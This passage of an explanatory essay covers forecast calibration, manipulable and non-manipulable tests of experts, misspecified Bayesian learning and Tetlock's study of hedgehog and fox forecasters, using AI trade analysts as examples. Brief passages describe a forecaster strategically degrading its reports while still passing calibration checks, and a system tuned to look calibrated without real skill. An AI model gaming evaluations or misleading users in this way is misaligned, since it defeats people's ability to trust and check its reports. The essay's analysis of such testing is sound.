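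More data would not help the first analyst. Suppose it starts by treating every restriction rate as equally likely and learns the rate by Bayes' rule, still assuming independent months. After *r* restrictions in *n* months, its forecast is (*r* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With 50 restrictions in 100 months, that is 51 ÷ 102, or 50%. If restrictions keep occurring in half the months, a longer record makes the analyst more certain that 50% is right.

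Separately checking the months that follow a restriction reveals the error. In 100 months, about 50 should follow a restriction, and about 40 of those should have another restriction, although the analyst gave each a 50% chance. If the months were independent, the probability of 40 or more restrictions in 50 such months would be about 1 in 84,000. Dawid proposed the same check for a forecaster who mistakes a sequence with memory for a series of coin tosses. The theorem applies to this check because the checker knows in advance which months follow a restriction.

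However many subsets a checker tests, the forecasts may still be miscalibrated on another. In their review *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give the example of the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over the whole sequence, over the odd-numbered periods and over the even-numbered ones. But it is miscalibrated over the periods that follow two zeros, where the outcome is always 1.

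A checker therefore needs some idea of where to look, and usually gets it from a theory. Someone who believes that months are independent has no reason to check the months after a restriction separately, nor does someone who thinks only economic interest matters have reason to do so for the months after a border clash. Anyone who takes military rivalry seriously would check the months after a clash first. If the same framework produces the forecasts and chooses the checks, the record may look good for a very long time even if the framework is wrong.

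A calibrated forecaster can also withhold information on purpose. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) use the same process, with rain in place of restrictions, to show that a forecaster who knows the true chances are 80% and 20% can report 60% and 40% instead and still pass a calibration test. Suppose the second trade analyst works for an insurer that sells cover against restrictions, and the company buys cover whenever the stated chance is at least 50%. With honest forecasts, the insurer would sell cover in half of the months. If the analyst said 50% every month, the insurer would sell cover in all of them, and the analyst would still be perfectly calibrated. For processes whose statistics stay the same over time, Jain and Perchet prove that an informed expert can pass in the long run with any forecasts made by merging truthful ones in the right proportions,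 and with no others.

### How to pass the test while knowing nothing

The independent-months analyst knew how often restrictions occurred, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even that. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the outcomes to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Nature can defeat any fixed rule, for instance by bringing a restriction whenever the forecast is below 50% and none otherwise, but a forecaster that may randomise can become as well calibrated as it likes on any sequence of outcomes.

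A forecaster can stay calibrated with very little randomness. The method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* randomizes only between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10%, and there have been three more restrictions than there should have been after its 40% forecasts and three fewer after its 50% forecasts. It tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two to announce next. If a restriction comes, it is equally likely to worsen the 40% record or improve the 50% record. If none comes, the 40% record is as likely to improve as the 50% record is to worsen. Whether a restriction comes cannot depend on how the coin will land, so the expected harm and the expected repair almost cancel in both cases. The forecaster can always find such a pair, because a 0% forecast can never have been too high and a 100% forecast can never have been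 too low. Somewhere between them, a forecast that has been too low or exactly right must sit next to one that has been too high or exactly right.

This procedure uses only the forecaster's own past forecasts and the outcomes, and makes no reference to governments, trade or economic interest. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) states that calibration "cannot distinguish true expertise from uninformative procedures".

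Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journal editors repeatedly rejected the result because they thought it "cannot be true". He had found a short proof in 1995. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any odds it used. The forecaster could then work out the real chance of each event and be calibrated by announcing it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in a finite game of this kind can guarantee as good an outcome without seeing the opponent's strategy as it could get by seeing it. So the forecaster must have a single randomised strategy that works against everything Nature could do.

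The same proof shows how long this might take. *N*³ periods are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*, measured as the average distance between forecasts and frequencies. For an error of 0.1, that is 1,000 periods, or 83 years of monthly forecasts. For an error of 0.05, it is 667 years. The forecaster may do much better on an ordinary sequence, since the guarantee has to cover the worst possible one. But a monthly analyst can't count on this method to produce good calibration within a few years whatever the government does. An AI that makes thousands of forecasts a day could reach good calibration in an afternoon if it learned the outcomes that quickly.

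### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Checking calibration on many subsets of the forecasts at once does not solve the problem, according to the Foster and Vohra review. If the record is long enough, an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated on every subset that a computer program could select using past outcomes.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. If a test ends after a fixed number of periods, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pass it with, say, 95% probability, then a forecaster who knows nothing about them can also pass it with 95% probability, whatever happens. The proof again uses a minimax theorem: a forecaster who knew how the outcomes were generated would pass, so some randomised strategy passes however they are generated. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this if the forecaster knows which tests are possible and how likely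 each is, because a random choice among tests of this kind is also a test of this kind.

These results show a weakness in testing a theory by its forecasts alone. If the forecaster is almost sure to pass whatever happens, the test has hardly any chance of refuting the theory, even if each forecast looks like a risky prediction. Foster and Vohra say Sandroni's theorem counts against the idea that anyone could verify a theory on purely empirical grounds.

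Some tests resist such gaming. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), the forecaster must hand over its whole theory before any data arrive, including what it would forecast after histories that never occur. The tester keeps a fixed list of infinite sequences, chosen so that every possible finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. For each sequence, the tester calculates a length such that, according to the theory, the real record is extremely unlikely to match the sequence for at least that long and later depart from it. The tester sets these probabilities smaller and smaller down the list, so that their total is very small. The full test rejects the theory if, however small the tester makes that total, the record matches some sequence for at least the calculated length and later departs from it.

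A forecaster that announces the true probabilities will pass the test with probability 1. If a forecaster picks its theory at random, however it randomises, there are sequences of outcomes on which the test is certain to reject it. These are nearly all possible sequences in a topological sense, which does not measure how probable they are. Olszewski and Sandroni say that an ignorant expert is not necessarily likely to fail, and that they are not confidently advocating the test. They also describe a version that can reject a theory after finitely many observations, but with no fixed limit on the number.

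Even people who never use the test can learn from why it works. It takes account of what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently, which an ordinary track record leaves out. A human expert could hardly make those predictions for thousands of imaginary histories, but a user can run an AI analyst on as many as computing time allows.

### What the results assume

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the tester knows nothing about the process and wants a test that would pass the true theory, whatever it is. Real testers usually know something. They may be confident that trade policy has some persistence, or that it does not depend on the digits of pi, and can fail a forecaster whose theory implies otherwise. But such knowledge doesn't always help. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) consider a tester who knows that the process is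 exchangeable, meaning that the order of outcomes does not affect the probability of a sequence. With a finite record, an ignorant forecaster can still game any test of its forecasts. With an infinite record, they construct a test that such a forecaster cannot game, though an infinite record would not be enough if the tester did not know that the process was exchangeable.

Other restrictions work better. The Foster and Vohra review describes a test for processes that a forecaster can eventually finish learning about. The forecaster must name a date by which it will know enough to make sharp predictions of future frequencies. An informed forecaster can meet this deadline, but an ignorant one cannot be sure of meeting it. This requirement is much like Popper's demand that theorists say beforehand what would refute their theory.

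We also learn little from the theorems about how hard it would be to game a test, because many of them prove that a strategy exists without giving a way to calculate it. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can also factor large numbers of a certain kind, which computer scientists believe is very hard. Plain calibration, however, can be achieved in ignorance by simple methods.

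The ignorant forecaster in these proofs is trying to pass the calibration test. An AI analyst that reports its real estimates is not, and its good record may well reflect some knowledge. However, developers could produce a similar effect without any deceit by the analyst if they adjusted a system until its calibration error was low and ignored its resolution. A user who sees only the calibration figure cannot tell these cases apart.

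Payment is another way to separate experts from impostors. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, study experts whose advantage is their ability to learn. Suppose a restriction has a 75% chance under one theory of the government and a 25% chance under another. The company pays an adviser $35 to name the less likely outcome, restriction or no restriction, and charges an $80 penalty if that outcome occurs. An impostor who thinks the two theories equally likely expects to lose $5. An expert can spend $2 on a study that identifies the correct theory 75% of the time. The study cuts the chance of the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, so the expert expects to gain $3 after paying for it. An impostor who is more confident in one theory might still accept the contract, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert would deter all impostors regardless of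 their beliefs.

### Comparing several forecasters

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging experts by the Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. It would rank the analyst who sees the runs above the one who does not. But a score of 0.25 alone would not show that a better score was possible, because no forecaster could expect to beat 0.25 if the months were independent. A rival's score of 0.16 shows that this government is more predictable than the first analyst's theory implies.

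*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what happened. In a typical ten months, eight repeat the previous month's result and two do not. Each repeat favours the runs analyst by 0.8 to 0.5, and each change favours its rival by 0.5 to 0.2. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the runs analyst by about 7 to 1 after ten months and by more than 300 to 1 after thirty. But the winner can still be wrong. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, a forecaster who always says 60% will beat one who always says 10%, although the true chance is 50%.

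A checker can also use a rival's forecasts to choose which subsets to examine. In Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's 2008 cross-calibration test, the checker groups months by the combination of forecasts that all the experts gave. Among the months when the first trade analyst said 50% and the second said 80%, restrictions occurred 80% of the time, so the first analyst fails and the second passes, even though nobody told the checker to look at months following a restriction. Kavaler and Smorodinsky explain that an informed expert is sure to pass this test, and that an ignorant expert tested alongside an informed one can pass only under a topologically small set of processes.

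A comparative test needs at least one expert who knows the truth. The Foster and Vohra review cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that if none of the experts does, they can all pass with false forecasts, even without coordinating. Several AI analysts with the same economic framework would add little to the comparison, because they would tend to give the same forecasts in the same months and so would not divide the record in any new way.

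### What recalibration repairs

If events that an overconfident analyst forecasts at 95% happen 60% of the time, a user can recalibrate those forecasts by reading 95% as 60%. Foster and Hart distinguish between how a forecaster sorts days into groups and the probability it assigns to each group. Recalibration changes only the probabilities. When the observed frequencies are already known, it removes the calibration error from the Brier score and leaves the resolution unchanged, as long as groups with different frequencies stay separate.

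A user can correct forecasts as they arrive by replacing each one with the average outcome on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as the hindsight correction would, even if the world changes or an adversary chooses the outcomes. The method needs forecasts that recur often, so it would work slowly for an analyst that forecasts 61% one month and 63.5% the next.

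The benefit extends to decisions. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that once the groups are fixed, labelling each one with its average outcome gives the best score under every proper scoring rule. It also shows that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better by treating any forecast value as a different number. The shipping company can therefore treat a calibrated 50% as a 50% chance, although it would still do better with forecasts from an analyst who had noticed the runs.

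Recalibration fully corrects the forecasts of the analyst that said 100% and 0%. They become 80% and 20%, and its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16. But the method works equally well for an analyst whose theory is backwards. Suppose a fourth analyst believes that a restriction satisfies the producers who lobbied for it, so another is unlikely to follow. It forecasts 20% after a month with a restriction and 80% after a month without one, and its Brier score is 0.52. A user can learn from its record to read 20% as 80% and 80% as 20%. The corrected forecasts score 0.16, the same as those of the analyst who understood the runs. The fourth analyst still explains each month by satisfied producers, and anyone who judged this explanation by the corrected forecasts would think it well supported.

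Dawid argued that a coherent forecaster cannot recalibrate itself, because its forecast already takes its past results into account and it has no grounds for giving the same event a second probability. An outside user can still recalibrate the forecasts. Dawid also warned that recalibrated forecasts may have a satisfactory calibration curve and still be poorly calibrated on other subsets of the record.

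The independent-months analyst is an example of this second problem. Ordinary recalibration leaves its 50% forecasts at 50%. To improve them, someone must separate the months that follow a restriction from the rest and recalibrate each group separately. The forecasts then become 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and the score falls from 0.25 to 0.16. But the idea of separating the months came from outside the analyst's framework, which still treats them as independent.

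## What happens to a learner whose framework leaves out the truth

The independent-months analyst cannot discover that restrictions come in runs because none of the hypotheses it chooses from is the true one. A model with this flaw is called misspecified. Any learner with a false fixed framework has a misspecified model, and more evidence can make the learner very sure of something false.

### The least bad hypothesis

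Suppose a learner assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. Each head is four times as likely under the 80% hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds on 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If 100 flips give 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds on 80% grow by a factor of 4²⁰, or about a trillion. 80% is closer to the truth than 20%, but the learner is now practically certain of a figure that is 20 points too high.

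Statisticians measure how bad a hypothesis is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In words, this is the average amount per observation by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave. For a coin whose true chance of heads is *p*, and a hypothesis that puts the chance at *q*, it is:

divergence = *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

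The divergence is zero if the hypothesis is true and infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the 60% coin, the 80% hypothesis has a divergence of 0.105 nats and the 20% hypothesis has one of 0.382. The logarithm of the odds of 80% against 20% therefore rises by the difference, 0.277 nats, on an average flip. These gains add up over a long record, so the learner comes to favor the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

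Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a learner's beliefs end up confined to a set of hypotheses. The set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it may have several members if the model is incorrect, and the beliefs then need not settle on any of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to much richer models. They proved that the posterior gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided that the prior puts enough probability near them and the model is not too complex.

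The least bad hypothesis can be good enough for some purposes. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a statistician who estimates how one quantity depends on another and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. The estimated relationship can still converge to the true one.

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth can also be a poor choice for the person who has to use it. Suppose the government restricts trade in 10% of months, and the analyst's framework allows only a rate of 1% or 30%. The 30% hypothesis has the smaller divergence (0.116 against 0.144), because the logarithm heavily penalises a 1% forecast when a restriction comes. After 100 months with 10 restrictions, an analyst that began undecided would favour 30% by about 17 to 1. Yet a constant forecast of 1% would have a Brier score of 0.098, against 0.13 for a constant 30%, and lower scores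 are better. If the user judges forecasts by Brier score, more data would drive the analyst towards the worse ones. In the supplementary material to a paper on misspecified models, the Dutch statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen describe a similar mismatch, in which someone who wants small absolute errors, and so needs the median, uses a model built around squared errors, which finds the mean.

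If a learner's actions affect what it sees, they may also affect which hypothesis is least bad. Suppose the government restricts steel in 30% of months and grain in 10%, but the analyst assumes one rate for all goods. Its estimate will settle near 30% if it mostly follows steel and near 10% if it mostly follows grain. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such learners in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and find that the key to predicting their behaviour is how often they have taken each action.

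### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

The result is stranger if the hypotheses are equally bad. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give the same learner, still limited to 20% and 80%, a fair coin. The odds between the two hypotheses are 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails, and 100 flips of a fair coin seldom produce exactly 50 heads, so the learner usually ends up strongly favoring one hypothesis. A sensible learner would presumably stay undecided, since both hypotheses now have a divergence of 0.223.

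| Heads in 100 flips | Odds on the favoured hypothesis | Share of runs at least this uneven | Advantage of "fair coin" over the favoured hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 100% | 4.9 billion to 1 |
| 52 or 48 | 256 to 1 | 76% | 307 million to 1 |
| 54 or 46 | 65,536 to 1 | 48% | 19 million to 1 |
| 56 or 44 | 16.8 million to 1 | 27% | 1.2 million to 1 |

In about three runs out of four, the learner favours one of two equally wrong hypotheses by more than 250 to 1. The last column compares the probabilities that a fair coin and the favoured hypothesis give to the record. After 54 heads, the learner finds 80% overwhelmingly more credible than 20%, although a fair coin makes the same flips 19 million times more probable than 80% does. Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with one another, so the learner's odds don't show that all of them fit badly.

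The learner's calibration gets worse as it learns. Before the first flip, its prior is evenly split, so it forecasts heads with a probability of 50%, which is correct. After 52 heads in 100 flips, it forecasts heads with a probability of almost 80%, though the coin still lands heads half the time. Its expected Brier score has risen from 0.25 to about 0.34. Because the learner is coherent, it still assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

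Flipping the coin more often does not help, because the lead of heads over tails keeps wandering. In 10,000 flips it returns to zero about 80 times on average. Each time, the odds return to even before the learner becomes confident again, perhaps of the opposite hypothesis. If the coin had a bias of 80%, the average number of returns would be less than one, however long the record. The full history of the learner's odds can therefore reveal that something is wrong, even though the odds at any one time may look decisive. Grünwald and van Ommen cite Yang's 2007 conjecture that the same effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

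### Intervals that miss too often

Many learners report a range as well as a best guess. Suppose the trade analyst estimates how long a restriction delays a shipment on average. It assumes that individual delays have a standard deviation of one day, and it never revises this assumption. The true figure is three days. After 100 shipments, the analyst reports a 95% interval of about 0.2 days either side of its estimate. But the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 days, so the interval contains the true average only 49% of the time. After 10,000 shipments, the interval and the spread of the estimates are both ten times narrower, so the interval still contains the true average only 49% of the time.

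*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) uses an example of this form to show that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If the true standard deviation were half a day, the analyst's 95% intervals would almost never miss. More generally, the paper proves that with enough data, the posterior in a smooth model approaches a bell curve whose width depends on the variability the model assumes, while the spread of the estimate depends on the real variability. The width and the spread match if the model is correct, but generally not otherwise.

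In the shipping example, the interval is at least centred in the right place. Suppose instead that a learner allowed only biases from 60% to 100% and was given a fair coin. As it saw more flips, it would report narrower and narrower intervals just above 60%, and none would contain the true value of 50%.

*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) corrects the width of the intervals by replacing the usual likelihood with an approximation that takes the observed variability into account. Under weak conditions, the intervals then cover the least bad value in the model at the stated rate, whether or not the model is correct. For the average delay, that value is also the true one, but for the learner that starts at 60%, even a perfectly reliable interval would exclude the truth.

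### More hypotheses, worse beliefs

Grünwald and van Ommen tested whether a learner with a long list of hypotheses is safer than one with two. They used linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted predictors. In their main experiments only four predictors mattered, but the learner considered models with no predictors, the first one, the first two, and so on up to the first 50. All the models assumed that the random noise in the data was equally large everywhere.

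In one version of the experiment, the noise assumption was true, and ordinary Bayesian learning soon found the four-predictor model and predicted well. In the other version, a coin toss decided whether each data point was exactly zero, in both the predictors and the outcome, or had twice the usual noise variance. Every model was now false, but the four-predictor model still gave the best predictions available and fitted the zero points perfectly. The learner nevertheless shifted its belief to models with far more predictors. Up to about 100 data points, its squared error was around three times that of the best model on its list, and it underestimated its own errors. It recovered only with much more data. Extending the list to 100 predictors delayed recovery further, although the same extension did no harm when the noise assumption was true.

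This happens because a Bayesian learner forecasts with a mixture of its hypotheses, and the mixture can be better than any of them. For example, the two-hypothesis coin learner, at even odds, combines 20% and 80% into a perfect forecast of 50%. In the regression experiment, a mixture of complicated models forecast the zero points very precisely. Under the logarithmic score, which Bayes' rule uses to weight hypotheses, the mixture gained more on those points than it lost on the noisy ones, so its overall score was excellent even though the individual models the learner gave weight to were poor.

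Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a nasty example. The learner eventually recovers with a finite list, but their experiments suggest, without proving, that it never would with an infinite one. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that such a failure occurs in a more artificial problem. In the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) add that the effect is smaller but persists when the easy points are not all identical. They also cite work by De Heide in which a repaired method did substantially better than ordinary Bayesian learning on several real data sets.

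### Giving each observation less weight

The repair is to raise each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. A rate of 1 is ordinary updating, and a rate of 0 means the learner never updates. With a rate of 0.4, each flip changes the odds by a factor of 1.74 instead of 4, so 54 heads in 100 flips produce odds of 84 to 1 instead of 65,536 to 1.

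The right learning rate depends on the truth, which is unknown, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it with a procedure called SafeBayes. SafeBayes tries a range of rates on the same data and picks the one with the lowest total loss. At each step, it scores the next outcome by the average logarithmic loss of the individual hypotheses, weighted by the learner's belief in each, rather than by the loss of their mixture. Choosing the rate by Bayes' rule fails because it again favors rates whose mixture predicts well. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a rate near 0.4. It did almost as well as ordinary updating when the models were correct and far better when they were not.

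*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compared four ways of choosing the learning rate by how often the resulting intervals contained the value they were meant to cover. The most reliable was one that Nicholas Syring and Martin had designed to achieve this coverage. In some examples, the misspecification was too severe for any method to overcome.

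A lower learning rate slows the learner down but does not add the missing hypothesis. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that if a single hypothesis is the least bad, such a learner becomes certain of it, as an ordinary Bayesian does, unless its learning rate shrinks towards zero. Given the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it would still settle on 80%, but would take longer.

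They study another form of caution, in which the learner works out the Bayesian answer and moves only part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × Bayesian posterior

If the weight *w* shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1 divided by the number of observations, the forecasts approach the best mixture of the hypotheses. For the 60% coin, the learner ends up with two-thirds of its belief on 80% and one-third on 20%, so it forecasts 60% and is perfectly calibrated, although both hypotheses are false. Bervoets and colleagues suggest that this division of belief could serve as a warning, since a learner with a correct model would settle on one hypothesis.

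The method cannot produce forecasts outside the mixtures. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is outside them, so the learner would keep forecasting 80%. The method also wouldn't help the analyst who treats months as independent. Any mixture of constant restriction rates is another constant rate, so that analyst would still end up forecasting about 50% every month.

### Keeping some probability for a rival

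A simpler remedy is to put the missing hypothesis on the list. Suppose the independent-months analyst gives 5% of its belief to the view that restrictions come in runs, so that each month repeats the last with probability 0.8. As in the comparison of the two analysts, each repeat multiplies the odds on runs by 1.6 and each change multiplies them by 0.4. If the runs are real, the average gain per month is:

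0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19 nats

The rival view starts at odds of 1 to 19, so it needs ln 19, or 2.94 nats, of evidence to reach even odds. On average, that takes about 15 months, and reaching 19 to 1 takes about 31. In about 15% of records, the rival would still be behind after 31 months. Starting with a smaller share adds surprisingly little delay. Even odds take about 24 months from a share of 1% and about 72 from one in a million, but a view that starts at zero stays at zero.

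An analyst loses little by reserving 5% for runs if the months turn out to be independent. With the other 95% on independence, it always gives the record at least 0.95 times the probability it would have given without considering runs, so it loses at most ln(1 ÷ 0.95), or 0.05 nats, however long it forecasts. If the runs are real, it loses at most ln 20, or 3 nats, compared with an analyst that believed in them from the start. An analyst that refuses to consider runs loses 0.19 nats every month, and its total loss passes 3 nats in the sixteenth month.

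### The trouble with "some other theory"

All this arithmetic requires a named rival theory that gives a probability for a repeated month. An honest analyst would also like to keep some probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers call "some other theory is true" the catch-all hypothesis. It has no definite likelihood, because nobody can say how probable a tariff in March would be if the true explanation of trade policy were one that no one has formulated. Without that number, Bayes' rule cannot be used to raise or lower the 5%.

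The analyst could make up a number and say that an unknown theory gives each outcome 50%. But the independent-months analyst's main theory also gives each outcome 50%, so its catch-all would stay at 5% forever. A catch-all like this gains belief only when the main theory predicts worse than a 50% guess would. If it stays at 5%, it also barely changes the forecasts. For example, a learner with 95% of its belief on an 80% chance of heads and 5% on a 50% chance would forecast 78.5%.

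A better reply replaces the vague alternative with a broad but definite one. The analyst could reserve its 5% for the view that months repeat at some constant rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Suppose 24 of the next 30 months repeat the month before. The odds of this broad rival against independence then rise by a factor of 58, from 1 to 19 to about 3 to 1. The odds of the specific rival, which set the rate at 0.8 in advance, rise by a factor of 325 and reach 17 to 1. The broad rival gains less because it spreads probability over rates that proved wrong, but it would also have let the analyst detect a repeat rate of 0.3, which the specific rival would have missed.

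Statisticians can take this much further by using models flexible enough to approximate almost any process. Wu and Martin accept that such models make misspecification virtually impossible, but consider them overkill for someone who wants to know only one or two quantities. A longer list may still omit the truth. For example, a rival that allows every repeat rate does not cover border clashes. In the regression experiment, 50 extra predictors made a misspecified learner slower to recover.

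The remaining reply is that we can notice a theory failing without having a rival to it. Grünwald and van Ommen side with statisticians who treat model checking as an essential part of Bayesian practice, and their experiment gives an example. After about 90 data points, the learner's mixture had outperformed the best single model by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the learner's own prior. That is good evidence against the whole set of models, and it doesn't require a likelihood for "something else". Betting against a framework at its own odds tests it in the same way.

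Strict Bayesians may object that such checks are ad hoc, because evidence should change beliefs only through Bayes' rule. Grünwald and van Ommen answer that people in machine learning successfully use Bayesian methods with models they know to be false, so the probabilities in those models were never anyone's real beliefs. The shipping company can doubt its analyst from outside. Its practical problem is that a failed check shows only that something is wrong, and someone still has to think of the runs and add them to the list.

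The months that suggested a late rival explanation should not count as evidence for it, since its author chose it to fit them. If the company notices the runs after 30 months and gives this explanation a 5% probability, it should count only the months that follow, and can expect to wait another 15 months before the odds are even.

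## How experts with one big idea have done at forecasting

The mathematics of misspecified models shows how a false framework can ruin a learner's forecasts, but not how often this happens to real forecasters or how much accuracy they lose. The best-known evidence is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics for a living.

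According to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019), Tetlock recruited 284 experts, including professors, officials and journalists, and collected roughly 28,000 predictions from them between 1984 and 2003. The Spanish publisher Capitán Swing puts the number at about 82,000, perhaps because it counts each probability an expert gave to a possible outcome as a separate prediction. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) recall questions from 1988 that looked up to five years ahead, including whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf.

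Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, his term for resolution. He also examined how the experts reasoned. In his first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he writes that good judges should both "get it right" and "think the right way", that is, hold consistent beliefs and change them in response to evidence.

### Berlin's hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock looked for traits that separated the better forecasters from the worse. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Whether an expert was on the left or the right didn't matter either. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Style of thinking was the trait most strongly linked to accuracy, and Tetlock described it in terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

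In a 1953 essay, Berlin took up a line by the Greek poet Archilochus, that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. He called Plato a hedgehog, because Plato saw the world through a single idea, and Aristotle a fox. Berlin later said he had meant this as an intellectual game. Tetlock measured how fox-like or hedgehog-like the experts were by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". He weighted their answers using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, and combined them into one score. He reported a reliability of 0.81 for the scale, where 1 would mean the answers were perfectly consistent with one another. Another Overcoming Bias post, *Quiz*, turns the questionnaire into a test for readers.

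Hedgehogs work within a single tradition and like simple explanations, while foxes combine ideas from several traditions and expect exceptions. Most people fall somewhere between the two. The two groups also talked differently, with hedgehogs more likely to say "moreover" than "however", according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

### How both groups compared with simple rules

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists approximate scores from the book on a combined measure of accuracy, where higher is better.

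| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of the trend in each case | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of the trend in each case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Base rates for the whole period of the study | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow version | −0.025 |
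| Base rates from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |

Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than guessing but worse than rules that extended the recent trend. The forecasts of the best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and those of the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the best statistical models explained 47% on average. Replacing the experts with those models would therefore have improved accuracy more than choosing foxes over hedgehogs. One of the rules had an unfair advantage because it used base rates for the whole period, which included events that had not yet happened when the experts made their forecasts.

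In *Expert Political Judgment*, according to Collins, foxes did better than hedgehogs on discrimination as well as calibration. Recalibration could have corrected the hedgehogs' overconfidence, but not their weaker ability to tell which events were likely.

Tetlock also had the experts forecast events outside their own fields. Foxes did better within their fields than outside them, but hedgehogs did worse, which low ability can't easily explain. Hedgehogs were especially weak on long-range questions in their own fields. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte suggests that their accuracy fell as they projected a rigid view further ahead, and that knowing more made them less flexible. Knowing more facts probably also helps an expert with one theory build a more convincing case for whatever the theory predicts.

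Most experts overestimated the probability of change from the status quo. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes, and hedgehogs with extreme political or economic views did worst.

### What experts did when they were wrong

Tetlock compared how much experts changed their beliefs after an outcome with the change Bayes' rule implied, given the probabilities they had stated beforehand. LeCompte reports that foxes made, on average, 59% of the implied change after a failed forecast and 60% after a successful one, while hedgehogs made 19% and 80%. Some hedgehogs became more confident in their view after a failed forecast.

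The trade analyst in the opening example started out 99% confident in economic interest, and its confidence fell to 9% after three months of contrary evidence. If it had made only 59% of the change Bayes' rule required each time, as the foxes did, its confidence would have fallen to 44%. If it had made only 19% of the change, as the hedgehogs did, it would still be 88% confident.

The hedgehogs' uneven treatment of success and failure does more harm over a long record. Suppose an expert is undecided between a favourite theory and a rival. Each event has a probability of 60% under the favourite theory and 40% under the rival, and the events alternate between happening and not happening. Under Bayes' rule, each success and the following failure cancel out, so the expert should be back at 50% after every pair. An expert who updated at the foxes' average rates would stay very close to 50%, but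 one who updated at the hedgehogs' rates would be 91% confident in the favourite theory after ten successes and ten failures. The averages may not apply to any one person, but an asymmetry of that size is enough to produce near certainty from evidence that favours neither theory. This is belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further towards what one already believed, whatever the evidence.

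Experts who had been wrong usually had a reason for not changing their minds. Tetlock recorded seven kinds of defence. The examples here are invented, and each imagines an analyst who had been almost sure that a steel tariff would come by June.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The test was unfair | "I said a tariff would follow a surge in imports, and this was no real surge." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have allowed for the earthquake." |
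| Almost right | "The cabinet rejected it by one vote." |
| Only the timing was off | "It will come next year." |
| Politics is unpredictable | "No one could have forecast this." |
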